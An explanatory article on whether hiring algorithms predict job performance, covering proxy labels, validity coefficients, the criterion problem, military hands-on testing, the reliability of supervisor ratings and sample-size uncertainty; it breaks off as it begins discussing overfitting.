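# Can AI pick good employees? Hiring algorithms when job performance is slow and hard to measure

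## How hiring algorithms learn, and what it means for one to work

A hiring algorithm is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants. Employers often use one because they receive more applications than recruiters can read. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined records from 156 employers, where each position drew an average of 2,404 applications.

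Suppose 500 people apply for ten jobs in a call centre, a tool ranks them, and the employer hires the top ten. The most direct test of the ranking is whether people with higher scores later do the job better. That takes months or years to find out, and the employer never sees how the 490 rejected applicants would have done. Much of the evidence that vendors and researchers offer instead is about an easier question, such as whether the tool's assessments match those of recruiters.

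### Where software acts

Software is now used at every stage of hiring, and *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2023) surveys these uses. In advertising, programs write job descriptions and choose who sees them, so some people never learn of the vacancy. In screening, programs extract skills and experience from résumés and score them against the job description, and online questionnaires filter out applicants who lack, say, a driving licence. In assessment, applicants play games that measure traits such as appetite for risk, or record video answers to set questions, and a model scores the recordings on facial expression, sentence length or tone of voice.

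People still conduct most interviews, but this is changing. In a survey of nearly 1,400 workers reported by HR Dive, 34% said their companies used AI for interviews, and half of those companies let the AI conduct them. When an employer is ready to make an offer, other tools estimate how likely the candidate is to accept a given salary and bonus.

Once people start work, the employer's systems record their ratings, promotions and departures, and developers use those records to build the next screening tool. Fabris and colleagues call this a feedback loop.

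Proof that an algorithm works matters most at screening and assessment, because a low score can end an application before anyone has read it. Pymetrics, the company Bommasani and colleagues studied, recommended 58% of applicants for the average position. The rest were likely to be rejected without a person reviewing their applications.

Nobody knows precisely how many employers use such tools. The most widely quoted figure is 90%. Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, give roughly the same figure but qualify it with "allegedly". It appears to come from *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues at Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. According to a passage reprinted by Job Market Monitor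 (2022), more than 90% of employers in the survey used their recruiting management systems to filter or rank applicants at the outset. These systems are office software for advertising vacancies, scoring candidates and scheduling interviews. Their filters need not be learned from data, and may be as simple as a rule that rejects everyone without a degree. Only 75% of US employers used such technology at all, according to Recruiting News Network (2021), so the 90% is presumably a share of those that did.

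A better recent estimate is that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting. It comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, for which SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025. Even this figure is rough. SHRM did not weight the answers to match the wider economy, its report gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another, and "recruiting" includes tasks like interview scheduling.

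*Artificial Intelligence in Human Resource Management* (2025), a report by the Austrian communications regulator RTR, draws on telephone interviews in late 2024 with a random, weighted sample of 701 firms with at least 50 staff. Some 23% used AI in recruitment, most of them to write job advertisements. Only a quarter of that 23%, or about 6% of all the firms, used it to assess or pre-select applicants. In a 2026 survey of 1,500 US hiring managers by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools, 58% used AI to screen résumés. Country and date explain some of the gap between 6% and 58%. Much of the rest probably reflects whom each survey reached and what they took "AI" to mean.

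In SHRM's survey, 56% said they did not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

### What the tools learn from

Most purpose-built tools rely on supervised learning, which means fitting a model to past cases whose outcomes are known so that it can predict the outcomes of new ones. The developer gathers records of past applicants or employees and describes each person by a set of features, such as years of experience, words in a résumé, or reaction times in a game. Each record also gets a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict. A fitting procedure adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close to the labels as it can. The developer then tests the model on cases that were not used in the fitting and, if the errors look tolerable, runs it on new applicants.

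The test on held-back cases measures only how well a model predicts its label. A model can predict "was invited to interview" very accurately and still be useless for finding people who do the job well. So the first thing to ask about any hiring tool is what label it was trained to predict.

In many tools the label is a past hiring decision or a recruiter's rating. These are proxy labels, which stand in for the outcome that matters, job performance. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025), a review, describes a 2016 study in which a model scored the text of professional candidates' applications to predict the ratings that trained assessors gave them. The model's scores agreed with the assessors' ratings about as well as the assessors agreed with one another, at a correlation of roughly 0.60. Such a model could save an employer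 a great deal of reading, but this result doesn't show whether the assessors were choosing the right people.

Job platforms often use data further removed from job performance, such as who clicked on an advertisement or applied. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that this behaviour mixes up whether a person saw the job, whether they wanted it, and whether they were qualified for it.

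Other tools learn from a performance measure, which is anything an employer records as a sign of how well someone does the job, such as a supervisor's rating, sales or length of stay. Campion's examples include a 2019 study that used schoolteachers' work histories to predict their performance and departures, and a 2023 study that predicted warehouse workers' performance and turnover together. This label is much closer to what the employer wants, but it is harder to get because someone has to hire people, watch them work and record the results.

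pymetrics falls somewhere between the two. For each client it took at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones, then fitted a model to tell the two groups apart from the way they played its games. A score above 0.5 produced a recommendation. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to include. If it chose its best performers, some information about performance entered the label; if it chose whoever was available, the model learned to recognise people who resembled the existing staff. Bommasani and colleagues had data on 4.2 million applications and still could not say how good the models were at finding suitable people, because they had no outside measure of it.

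General language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn from vast amounts of text. If an employer uses one without further training, it has not learned from any hiring outcomes. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies use them this way, but note that reliable statistics are unavailable because of business secrecy.

Whatever a hiring tool learned from, somebody has to check its scores against job performance to find out whether it works. A tool that learned to copy interviewers could predict performance rather well if the interviewers were good judges. Campion cites a 2024 study of automated video interviews whose scores predicted both human hiring ratings and, for call centre and maintenance employees, supervisors' ratings of their work. Even a tool trained on performance data could fail on a new group of applicants.

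### How to check one

Psychologists who study personnel selection use "validity" to mean the extent to which evidence supports using a score to predict performance in a particular job. The same software may therefore be valid for one job but not another.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a hypothetical employer that wants to reject applicants automatically when a model predicts that they will leave within a year. The model did well on employees hired under the old process, and managers now describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The proposal rests on three claims: that the model predicts retention, that a low score is evidence of character, and that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. The employer has evidence only for the first claim, and only for people it has already hired. People leave jobs because of long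 commutes or bad shift patterns, so even an accurate prediction of departure would be weak evidence of poor diligence. The policy could also hurt the employer if some of its best workers are people who leave quickly.

The usual way to test the forecasting claim is a validation study, which compares selection scores with performance measures for the same people. *Guidance for the Interpretation of Validity Coefficients*, written by Johnson and DeKoekkoek for the test vendor SHL, describes two designs. In a predictive study, the employer scores applicants before choosing among them, waits until the new hires have been in the job for some time, and then compares their scores with their performance. In a concurrent study, the employer gives the assessment to current employees and collects their managers' ratings at about the same time.

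The predictive design tests the tool as it will be used, but the most rigorous version is hard for an employer to carry out. The call centre would have to score all 500 applicants, hide the scores from whoever makes the hiring decisions, hire as it always had, and wait a year. If it used the scores to hire, it would learn only how high scorers perform.

A concurrent study can be finished in weeks. Johnson and DeKoekkoek say it is the more common design, both for practical reasons and because employers want evidence before they use a test. But current employees are not representative of applicants. An earlier process selected them, some of the best have since been promoted, some of the worst have left, and experience has narrowed the differences among those who remain. The results may still apply to applicants, but anyone who assumes so has to justify it.

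### What a validity coefficient is worth

Both designs produce a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between a selection score and a measure of job performance. Performance is measured after the selection score or, in a concurrent study, at about the same time. A coefficient of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, but most people find the values in between hard to interpret.

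Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offered a translation. Take two applicants at random. How often does the one with the higher score turn out to be the better performer? If scores and performance jointly follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve, in two dimensions) with correlation r, the probability is

0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

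with the angle in radians. The formula comes from a short piece of geometry. Subtract one applicant's score from the other's, do the same for performance, and rescale both differences to unit variance. They are again normal with correlation r, so the performance difference equals r times the score difference plus √(1 − r²) times an independent normal term. Plot the score difference against that independent term and the cloud of points is perfectly round, which means that the probability of landing in any wedge is the wedge's angle divided by 2π. The wedge where both differences are positive has an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). The higher scorer is also the better performer when both differences are negative, so the probability doubles, and the formula follows.

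East Carolina University's *CL*, a teaching note on the statistic, tabulates the results:

| Validity coefficient (r) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the higher scorer is the better performer | 50% | 53% | 56% | 60% | 63% | 67% | 75% | 86% |

In the note's example, fathers' and sons' heights correlate at about 0.40, so if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son.

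At r = 0.3 the tool ranks four pairs in ten the wrong way round, and at 0.5 it ranks one in three wrong. Campion estimates that the machine-learning tools in published studies do about as well as mental ability tests, with a correlation of 0.20 as observed and 0.40 after statistical corrections for flaws in the data. By Dunlap's formula, the tools rank 56% of pairs correctly at the observed correlation, and 63% if the corrections are sound.

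But comparing random pairs understates the value of a tool that picks from a large pool. Suppose r is 0.3 across all 500 call centre applicants. The ten highest scores average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so those ten people's expected performance is 0.3 × 2.4, or roughly 0.7, standard deviations above the average applicant's. More than three in four of them would outperform the average applicant, compared with one in two if the employer picked at random. An employer that hires thousands of people a year should want that gain, even though the tool will be wrong about many individuals.

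All of these calculations assume that the performance record is accurate and complete, but it has four faults. It is noisy, because managers often disagree about the same employee and part of any rating is chance. It is late, because a year's performance takes a year to observe, and the employer has jobs to fill in the meantime. It is incomplete, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. It can also be biased. If managers rate one group below another for the same work, a model that learns from their ratings repeats the difference.

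## What employers record as good performance

Nobody can check a measure of job performance against a better one, because there is no agreed record of how well people really work. An easy way to see the difficulty, Gottfredson (1991) suggests in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, is to ask a group of people in the same job how an employer should measure their work.

Observing workers more closely would not remove the need to judge what counts as good performance. In *The Development of Job Performance Measures* (1991), the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered a case in which researchers videotaped workers' every action for several weeks. The researchers would still have to decide which actions mattered, how to score each one and how to combine the scores. The video could also miss critical tasks that come up only in emergencies,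 and it would show little of tasks that happen mostly in the worker's head, such as tracing a fault in a complex machine.

### The criterion problem

Psychologists call a performance measure a criterion, and the difficulty of finding a good one the criterion problem. American psychologists faced this problem on a large scale during the Second World War. The National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) reports that the Army Air Force sent 1,311 men into pilot training regardless of their scores on its selection tests. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed to finish, compared with 24% of those in the highest. The tests were excellent predictors of who would complete training.

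Navy psychologists led by John Jenkins wanted to know whether such tests also picked out good combat pilots, a subject he wrote about in his 1946 article "Validity for What?" They asked 2,872 pilots with combat experience to name two men they would gladly fly with and two they would not. None of the tests predicted these nominations to any marked degree, and the Army Air Force's combat study had the same result. The tests may have been somewhat better than this suggests, because combat pilots had already got through selection and training, which weakens any correlation, and because nominations are a crude measure. But the services had learned very little about combat from the impressive results in training.

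Such measures stand in for what the psychologist Robert Thorndike called the "ultimate criterion" in 1949. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) quotes his definition of it as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training". It is an idea that nobody can record. For an administrative assistant, the textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* suggests that it might include communication skills, knowledge of procedures, punctuality, initiative, typing, filing, and relations with clients and colleagues, and notes that this list is only partial. Any real performance measure covers only some of these things.

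In 1965 another psychologist, Rains Wallace, complained that his profession concentrated on "criteria that are predictable rather than appropriate". Machine learning makes this mistake easier to make, because models get the best test results on the labels that are easiest to predict, even if those labels have little to do with the job.

Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed 75 years of work on measuring job performance. They describe a shift from "brute prediction" towards asking what the measures mean, with calls to validate the performance measures themselves. They also describe "competing values" from which to view performance. A sales director and a complaints department may disagree about who the best salesperson is even if both have their facts right.

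### Deficiency and contamination

A performance measure is deficient if it omits part of the job. For example, calls handled per hour is a deficient measure of call centre work because it leaves out whether workers solved the callers' problems.

A measure is contaminated if it includes things other than performance. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching note from the American society for workplace psychologists, gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decision-making. The score may influence the rating as much as the employee's actual decisions do. A validation study would then find that the test predicts performance, partly because the supervisor had seen the score. An employer that shows managers an algorithm's scores for their new hires runs the same risk.

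Most measures have both faults, and how much harm they do depends on the data the model uses to predict performance. Gottfredson points out that contamination distorts selection when it is correlated with the predictors. Suppose customers of the call centre buy more in the evening. If managers assign shifts at random, sales figures become noisier, but a model trained on them learns nothing false about who sells well. But if parents of young children avoid evening shifts, and many of them have a gap in their résumés, the model will learn to give lower scores to applicants with résumé gaps, although the gaps have nothing to do with selling. A model that searches hundreds of résumé features is more likely to find such a correlation than a psychologist with four aptitude tests.

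### The measures already on file

**Supervisor ratings** exist for almost every job, are cheap to collect and seem reasonable to employers. According to the National Research Council, that is why they are the most common measure in validation studies outside the military. A good supervisor notices things that counts of output miss, such as whether someone helps colleagues or stays calm with an angry customer. But supervisors often let one general impression affect every item on the form, rate people higher than their work deserves, or give everyone much the same mark. They also disagree with one another. Researchers spent decades redesigning the forms, for instance by describing the behaviour that each point on the scale represented, but accuracy did not consistently improve.

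Ratings also depend on why they are collected. Gottfredson cites a 1983 finding that scores on the same measure, collected once for research and once for appraisal, are sometimes uncorrelated. An employer's database holds appraisal ratings, which managers give knowing that they may affect pay and promotion. A model trained on these ratings would favour people who make a good general impression on managers.

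**Output and sales** figures do not depend on anyone's opinion. They are available where work is easily counted, as in call centres, warehouses, shops and some factories. Psychologists have long complained that these figures cover only part of the job and vary with conditions the worker does not control. A mediocre salesperson with a rich territory can outsell a good one with a poor territory. A model trained on raw sales would favour people who resemble those with the rich territories, and a model trained on calls per hour would favour people who get callers off the phone quickly.

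**Promotion** usually means that one or more managers thought someone could do a bigger job. That judgement may be careful, but it concerns the next job more than the present one, and a promotion also depends on a vacancy. Only employers with several grades and many staff have enough promotions to train a model on. In the call centre, such a model would rank likely team leaders above people who would happily answer the phones well for ten years.

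**Length of stay** is on the payroll for every job and is usually accurate. Employers that spend heavily on training have good reason to care about it. But it doesn't measure the quality of the work. Unless the employer also notes why people leave, someone fired for incompetence after six months has the same record as someone who left then for a better job. The National Research Council's *Coda* (1991) observes that high-quality recruits are less likely to make a career in the military because they have greater opportunities elsewhere. A model trained on length of stay may therefore favour people with few alternatives.

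**Disciplinary records** cover conduct such as theft, unexplained absence and breaches of safety rules. They are most useful in jobs like driving, security and care work, where one bad employee can do great harm. Most employees have a clean record, so these records cannot distinguish adequate employees from excellent ones. They also depend on how closely employers watch their staff. A model trained on them would favour people who keep out of trouble, but also people who resemble staff with lenient managers.

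**The hiring decision** is only a proxy label, since it records what a recruiter thought before the applicant had done any work. It is attractive because it is available immediately for every job and every applicant, including rejected ones. A model trained on it would favour the kinds of people recruiters already favoured, whether or not the recruiters had good reasons.

### Testing people on the work itself

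All of these records are by-products of running an organisation. The US military made the most thorough attempt to measure performance directly. The attempt followed an error in scoring its entrance test, which let in about 250,000 recruits between 1976 and 1980 who would not normally have qualified. Congress wanted to know how this was affecting job performance, but the Defense Department could not say because it had traditionally checked the test against training results.

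The National Research Council's *Overview* (1991) describes the research that followed, the Job Performance Measurement project. It started in 1980, cost many millions of dollars and tested more than 15,000 service members, all in entry-level jobs. The National Research Council's *Improving Job Performance Criteria for Selection Tests* (1991) explains that the researchers chose hands-on tests as their benchmark because only observing people in their daily work comes closer to the job. Since such tests are expensive, the researchers also developed cheaper measures, hoping that one could serve as a substitute.

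For each job, they started with a list of 300 to 400 tasks and cut it to about 15. They then broke each task into steps that an examiner could mark as pass or fail. For a Marine inspecting a grenade launcher, the steps included pointing the weapon down range, setting the selector to safe, removing the magazine and checking for ammunition. The score for a task was generally the percentage of steps the person got right. Marine riflemen rotated through 14 stations, seven indoors and seven in the field, with up to 30 minutes at each. Former supervisors had trouble as examiners at first because they kept correcting people's mistakes. Testing took six to eight hours per person.

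Even these tests left out parts of the job. Only the Marine Corps included any live firing, and even it left out digging a fighting hole, which would have taken two-thirds of the six hours needed to test the skills in that part of the job. When a task put expensive equipment at risk, Air Force mechanics explained how they would do it rather than doing it. The researchers also deliberately left out motivation. They measured how well people could do the job and didn't try to measure how well they did it on an ordinary day.

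Within those limits, the tests worked well. In the two services that checked, scores almost never depended on who the examiner was. They depended much more on the choice of tasks, so a longer test would have given steadier scores. The method suits jobs made up of visible steps, and the Council did not expect it to transfer easily to managers.

The entrance test was moderately useful. Scores on its general-ability section correlated with hands-on performance in all 23 jobs the Council reports on. The median correlation was 0.26 before correcting for the narrower range of scores among people who had already been selected, and 0.38 after. By Dunlap's formula, the higher scorer in a random pair would be the better performer 58% of the time with a correlation of 0.26 and 62% of the time with 0.38. Recruits in the top ability group did slightly better in their first year than the lowest group did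 after more than three years.

The cheaper measures varied widely in how closely they tracked the hands-on scores:

| Measure | Jobs | Correlation with hands-on score |
|---|---|---|
| Interview about how to do a task | Three in the Air Force | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Written test of job knowledge | Army, Marine Corps and Navy jobs | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Supervisor's rating | Six in the Navy and Air Force | 0.15 to 0.37 |

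Supervisor ratings may well be the worst of the three measures, as the table suggests, but the correlations alone cannot prove it, as Gottfredson explains in a paper written for the same project. Two measures can correlate equally with a good benchmark and still have different faults. If the benchmark is flawed, the measure that resembles it most need not be the best. The hands-on tests used as the benchmark here left out effort and discipline, which supervisors see every day, so a rating that recorded effort perfectly could look poor in this comparison.

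A high correlation can also mislead if both measures share a fault. The entrance test and the job knowledge test were both written, multiple-choice exams, so people who were good at such exams had an advantage on both. In all 13 jobs where researchers could compare them, the entrance test predicted job knowledge scores better than it predicted hands-on scores. An employer that validated the entrance test against the job knowledge test would have overestimated the entrance test.

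The choice of measure also changed the apparent gap between groups. In limited data, Black service members scored 0.78 standard deviations below non-minority members on the job knowledge test, but only 0.36 below on the hands-on test. Gottfredson warns against assuming that the measure with the smaller gap is fairer. If a hands-on test leaves out skills the job needs, it is unfair to people who have those skills. A written test is unfair to people with weak verbal skills when it demands verbal skills the job doesn't require.

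The benchmark also depended on experts' judgements of how much each task should count towards a rifleman's total score. Land navigation correlated at 0.51 with the aptitude score that the Marines used for infantry jobs, and live rifle fire at only 0.13. Giving more weight to navigation and less to shooting would therefore have made the same aptitude score look more valid. The National Research Council did not object to the Marines' weights, but it insisted that someone had to judge whether they suited the Marines' mission.

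### One job, four applicants

Suppose the call centre sells insurance and has one job left to fill. It has trained three models, each on a different label, and all their predictions for these four applicants will be exactly right.

| Applicant | Policies sold per month | Supervisor's rating (out of 5) | Months before leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **42** | 3.1 | 8 |
| Ben | 30 | **4.3** | 14 |
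| Carla | 24 | 3.6 | **30** |
| Dev | 35 | 3.8 | 18 |

The sales model ranks Ana first, the ratings model ranks Ben first, and the model for length of stay ranks Carla first. Dev comes second on every list, so an equal average of the three ranks would put Dev first. But an employer who uses that average is still deciding that the three measures matter equally.

Arithmetic can settle part of the disagreement. Say each policy earns the company $100 and replacing an employee costs $6,000. Ana brings in $4,200 a month, and the cost of replacing her, spread over eight months, is $750 a month, which leaves $3,450. The same calculation gives about $3,170 for Dev, so the company should hire Ana. If a replacement costs $12,000, the company should hire Dev, because the figures become about $2,830 for him and $2,700 for Ana. The company can look up what a replacement costs, and a program can do the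 calculation.

The ratings are harder to include. Perhaps supervisors rate Ben highly because he explains the policies honestly and talks some customers out of buying. The company then has to decide how much income to give up for that honesty. It could estimate what complaints and cancellations cost and include that in the calculation. But if misled customers never complain, honesty costs the company money, and deciding whether to pay for it is a moral question that the company can't settle with sales data.

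An employer that trains the model only on profit is still choosing a measure, because it has decided that nothing else counts. Gottfredson calls the choice among measures "ultimately a matter of economic judgment and social values". An algorithm can find the applicants who best fit a goal, or show how much of one goal must be given up to achieve more of another, but someone still has to choose the goal, and that choice may affect people outside the organisation. The National Research Council gives the example of medical schools whose entrance exams test scientific knowledge but not clinical skill. Research might benefit while everyday treatment gets worse.

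With older selection tests, the choice of label sometimes made little difference to who was hired. An employer that has only written ability tests will tend to pick the same people whichever outcome it tries to predict, because the tests measure little besides ability. The Army found that adding measures of temperament and interests did little to improve predictions of technical skill but helped predict effort, discipline and fitness. Developers with rich data on each applicant can fit a model to whichever label they choose, so the choice is more likely to affect who gets hired.

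Gottfredson recommends that an employer first write down what it wants to achieve, then what kind of performance would help and why, and only then choose or build a measure. The employer should then check what the measure actually records, and change it if it doesn't record that kind of performance.

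## Noisy ratings and small samples

Suppose the call centre follows Gottfredson's advice and chooses supervisors' ratings to measure performance. Each rating still depends partly on who gave it, and the company may have only a few hundred of them. A hiring algorithm can then seem much better or worse than it is.

### How far two supervisors agree

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. To estimate it for ratings, researchers usually ask two supervisors to rate the same employees separately, then correlate the results. A correlation of 0.52 means that about half of the variation in one supervisor's ratings would recur in another's. The rest is specific to that supervisor or to the day she filled in the form.

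The usual estimate of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings is about 0.52, which *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* traces to several sources, including a 1996 review of earlier studies by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt. *Corrections for criterion reliability in validity generalization* (2016) pooled three such reviews and got the same number from 66 samples and 18,582 employees. A correlation of 0.52 is not much agreement. If one supervisor thinks Ana is better than Ben, Dunlap's formula gives a 67% chance that the other does too.

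Recent estimates are higher. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argue that older reviews included unsuitable pairs of raters, such as a direct supervisor and a more senior leader. They found 22 samples in which both raters supervised the employee directly, with an average correlation of 0.65 between their ratings. The average was 0.67 when supervisors gave the ratings for research and 0.60 when they gave them for the employer's own purposes. A hiring algorithm is most likely to learn from the employer's own ratings.

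*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also found an average reliability of 0.65, across 132 samples. Supervisors agreed less about managers (0.57) than about other staff (0.68), so Zhou and colleagues advise against using one average for every job. For a call centre, a figure near 0.65 is a better guess than 0.52.

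High reliability does not make ratings right. Two supervisors who share a prejudice will agree with each other.

### What noise does to a validity coefficient

Think of each rating as the employee's true performance plus noise that has nothing to do with the selection score. The noise does not change how far scores and performance rise and fall together, but it spreads the ratings out. A correlation is the first quantity divided by the spreads of both measures, so it shrinks:

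observed r = true r × √(reliability of the measure)

If a tool's scores correlate at 0.40 with true performance and the ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the scores will correlate with the ratings at 0.29, which is 0.40 times the square root of 0.52 (0.72). The tool would rank 63% of pairs of employees correctly but appear to rank only 59% correctly. Even a tool that predicted true performance perfectly would correlate with the ratings at only 0.72.

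Averaging several supervisors' ratings cancels some of the noise. If one rating has reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings as kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

| Ratings | Reliability | A true 0.40 appears as | A perfect tool would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, older estimate | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| One supervisor, recent estimate | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
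| Average of two, starting from 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Average of three, starting from 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.87 |

A second rating helps only if the second supervisor knows the employee's work. Where each team has one manager, there may be nobody else to ask.

### Whether to correct for it

Researchers often reverse the attenuation formula by dividing the observed coefficient by the square root of the reliability, which turns an observed 0.29 into 0.40. Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, defend this practice and argue that the corrected coefficient determines what a tool is worth to an employer. Employers want people who perform well, not just people one manager likes. Without a correction, a tool tested against careless ratings would look worse than an equally good tool tested against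 careful ones.

But the correction treats all disagreement between supervisors as error, and much of that disagreement is not random. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (Hoffman et al., 2010) cites two studies in which the peculiarities of individual raters accounted for much of the variation in ratings, an average of 58% in one and 72% in the other. Some of these peculiarities are matters of taste, and others may arise because two managers have seen different work.

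Suppose one of the call centre's supervisors listens only to sales calls and another only to complaints. Each rates what she hears with perfect accuracy, the two kinds of performance correlate at 0.52, and the company values them equally. If the tool correlates at 0.29 with each supervisor's ratings, its correlation with overall performance is 2 × 0.29 / √(2 + 2 × 0.52), or 0.33. The usual correction gives 0.40, which is too high because it treats real differences between the two kinds of performance as noise.

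*Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization* (LeBreton, Scherer and James, 2014) argues that this kind of inflation is widespread. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a coefficient of 0.40 "explains" 16%. Researchers once thought that was roughly the most selection tests could explain. Later studies credited a single test with 16% to 36%, and LeBreton and colleagues attributed much of the increase to the low reliabilities that researchers used in the formula. When they applied the usual corrections to several tests at once, the combined total looked suspiciously large. The 2016 article with the same title was a reply that defended 0.52 as accurate.

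Even when 0.52 is accurate, as it is for the two call centre supervisors above, the correction can still be wrong. It is sound when supervisors see the same work and differ only in taste or attention, but too generous when they see different work. Employers rarely know which applies, so they should ask vendors for the uncorrected coefficient as well. SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance* advises researchers to make no correction rather than an inaccurate one, and to use reliability figures from their own setting where they can. An observed correlation of 0.29 becomes 0.40 when corrected with a reliability of 0.52, but only 0.36 with a reliability of 0.65.

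### How much any test could predict

In *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) start from studies that divide the variation in ratings into parts. One part reflects the employee, regardless of who does the rating. Other parts come from how strict or lenient the rater is and how well a particular rater and employee get on. Foster and colleagues put the employee's part at 20% to 30% of the total and suggest 25% as a round figure. They argue that tests should in fairness be judged against this part alone, because an applicant's test score cannot predict the leniency of a manager she has never met.

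This makes tests look much better. A coefficient of 0.20 explains 4% of the variation in ratings, which is 16% of the predictable quarter. Foster and colleagues combined published results for ability tests, structured interviews, emotional intelligence tests and personality tests. Together the four explained 16.4% of the variation in ratings, or about 66% of the predictable quarter. They conclude that a couple of hours of testing captures most of what any test could, and that new tools may add little accuracy. If they are right, developers of hiring algorithms should compete on cost and fairness.

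Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024) reply in *Same as it ever was* that the predictable share is much larger than a quarter. The 25% figure comes mainly from research in which supervisors, colleagues and subordinates all rated the same people on several aspects of their work, and it counts only what was common to all the raters and all the aspects. If an employee sells very well but never helps a colleague, two supervisors might agree about that and a test might predict it, but the 25% excludes the difference between her selling and her helpfulness. When Sackett and colleagues added up everything that raters of the same kind agreed on, they got 67.7% of the variation between employees, or 52.5% if they also treated differences between the questions on the form as error.

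The higher figure is close to the recent reliability estimate of 0.65, and it suits the usual validation study, in which only supervisors rate employees. Using that figure, a coefficient of 0.20 explains about 6% of the predictable variation, and Foster's four tests together explain about 24%. That leaves much for better tools to explain, although some of it must depend on events after hiring, such as training or illness, which no applicant's data could reveal.

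Oh and Le add that Foster's method is mathematically equivalent to the old correction. Squaring a coefficient and dividing by 0.25 gives the same answer as correcting it with a reliability of 0.25 and then squaring. With an observed coefficient of 0.60, the tool would explain 144% of the predictable variation, which is impossible. Foster and colleagues had themselves complained about excessive corrections, citing a study that turned an observed correlation of 0.23 between mental ability and performance into 0.88 for some jobs. Most of that increase must come from the adjustment for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among people hired, because the correction for unreliable ratings, dividing 0.23 by √0.52, gives only 0.32.

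Dividing by 25% also assumes that the tests predict none of the other 75%. Ozkum, in *Do selection tests “really” work better than we think they do?*, dropped that assumption and simulated 1,000 employees using Foster's correlations. The tests explained 9.8% of the part attributable to the employee, compared with about 56% by Foster's method. The result depends on how Ozkum generated the data, so 9.8% is no better than 56% as an estimate for real employees, but the gap shows how much the assumption affects the estimate.

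In *E Pluribus Unum*, Cucina and Hayes object to relying on one supervisor's ratings. They want validation studies to include ratings from several supervisors and other measures, such as job knowledge tests and work samples. An employer's own ratings can be less useful than the average reliability suggests. They cite a government study of promotions at the US Drug Enforcement Administration, where the average rating of candidates was "almost a perfect 5". An algorithm can't learn to tell good agents from mediocre ones if nearly all of them have top marks.

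They also reject a proposal by Foster and colleagues to predict what each supervisor values and match new employees to supervisors on that basis. Staff change supervisors, and many shift workers report to several in a week. A model fitted to one manager's preferences might have a high validity coefficient without improving the work the company gets. Foster and colleagues do agree with Cucina and Hayes that researchers should collect ratings from more than one person whenever they can.

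### What a hundred hires can show

Noise would matter less if employers had plenty of data. Suppose the call centre has hired 100 people, and their selection scores and ratings have a correlation of 0.29. Another 100 hires from the same pool would give a somewhat different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that contains the true value in 95% of samples.

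The standard method for a correlation converts r to z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). Here z is 0.299 and the margin is 1.96/√97, or 0.199. The limits, 0.100 and 0.498, convert back to correlations of 0.10 and 0.46. The tool could therefore rank anywhere from 53% of pairs correctly, which would make it barely worth having, to 65%, which would put it among the best available. This interval is for the correlation with ratings, and correcting for their reliability would widen it to between 0.14 and 0.64.

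Many validation studies are about this size. The average one had 68 people, according to a 1976 study cited in *The Machines Aren't Taking Over (Yet)* (Allen, Affourtit and Reddock, 2020). A sample that small gave researchers only a 50% chance of detecting a real relation. More recent samples in research on performance average between 158 and 202 people. With 200 people, the interval around a correlation of 0.29 still runs from 0.16 to 0.41. Narrowing it to 0.05 either way takes about 1,300 people.

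Validation studies need larger samples when performance ratings are noisy. A study would need about 47 employees to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.40 from zero if it measured performance perfectly, but about 90 if it used ratings with a reliability of 0.52.

### Fitting noise

Those calculations apply to a scoring formula fixed in advance. A machine-learning model learns its formula from the data, and the more inputs it has, the more chance patterns it can pick up.

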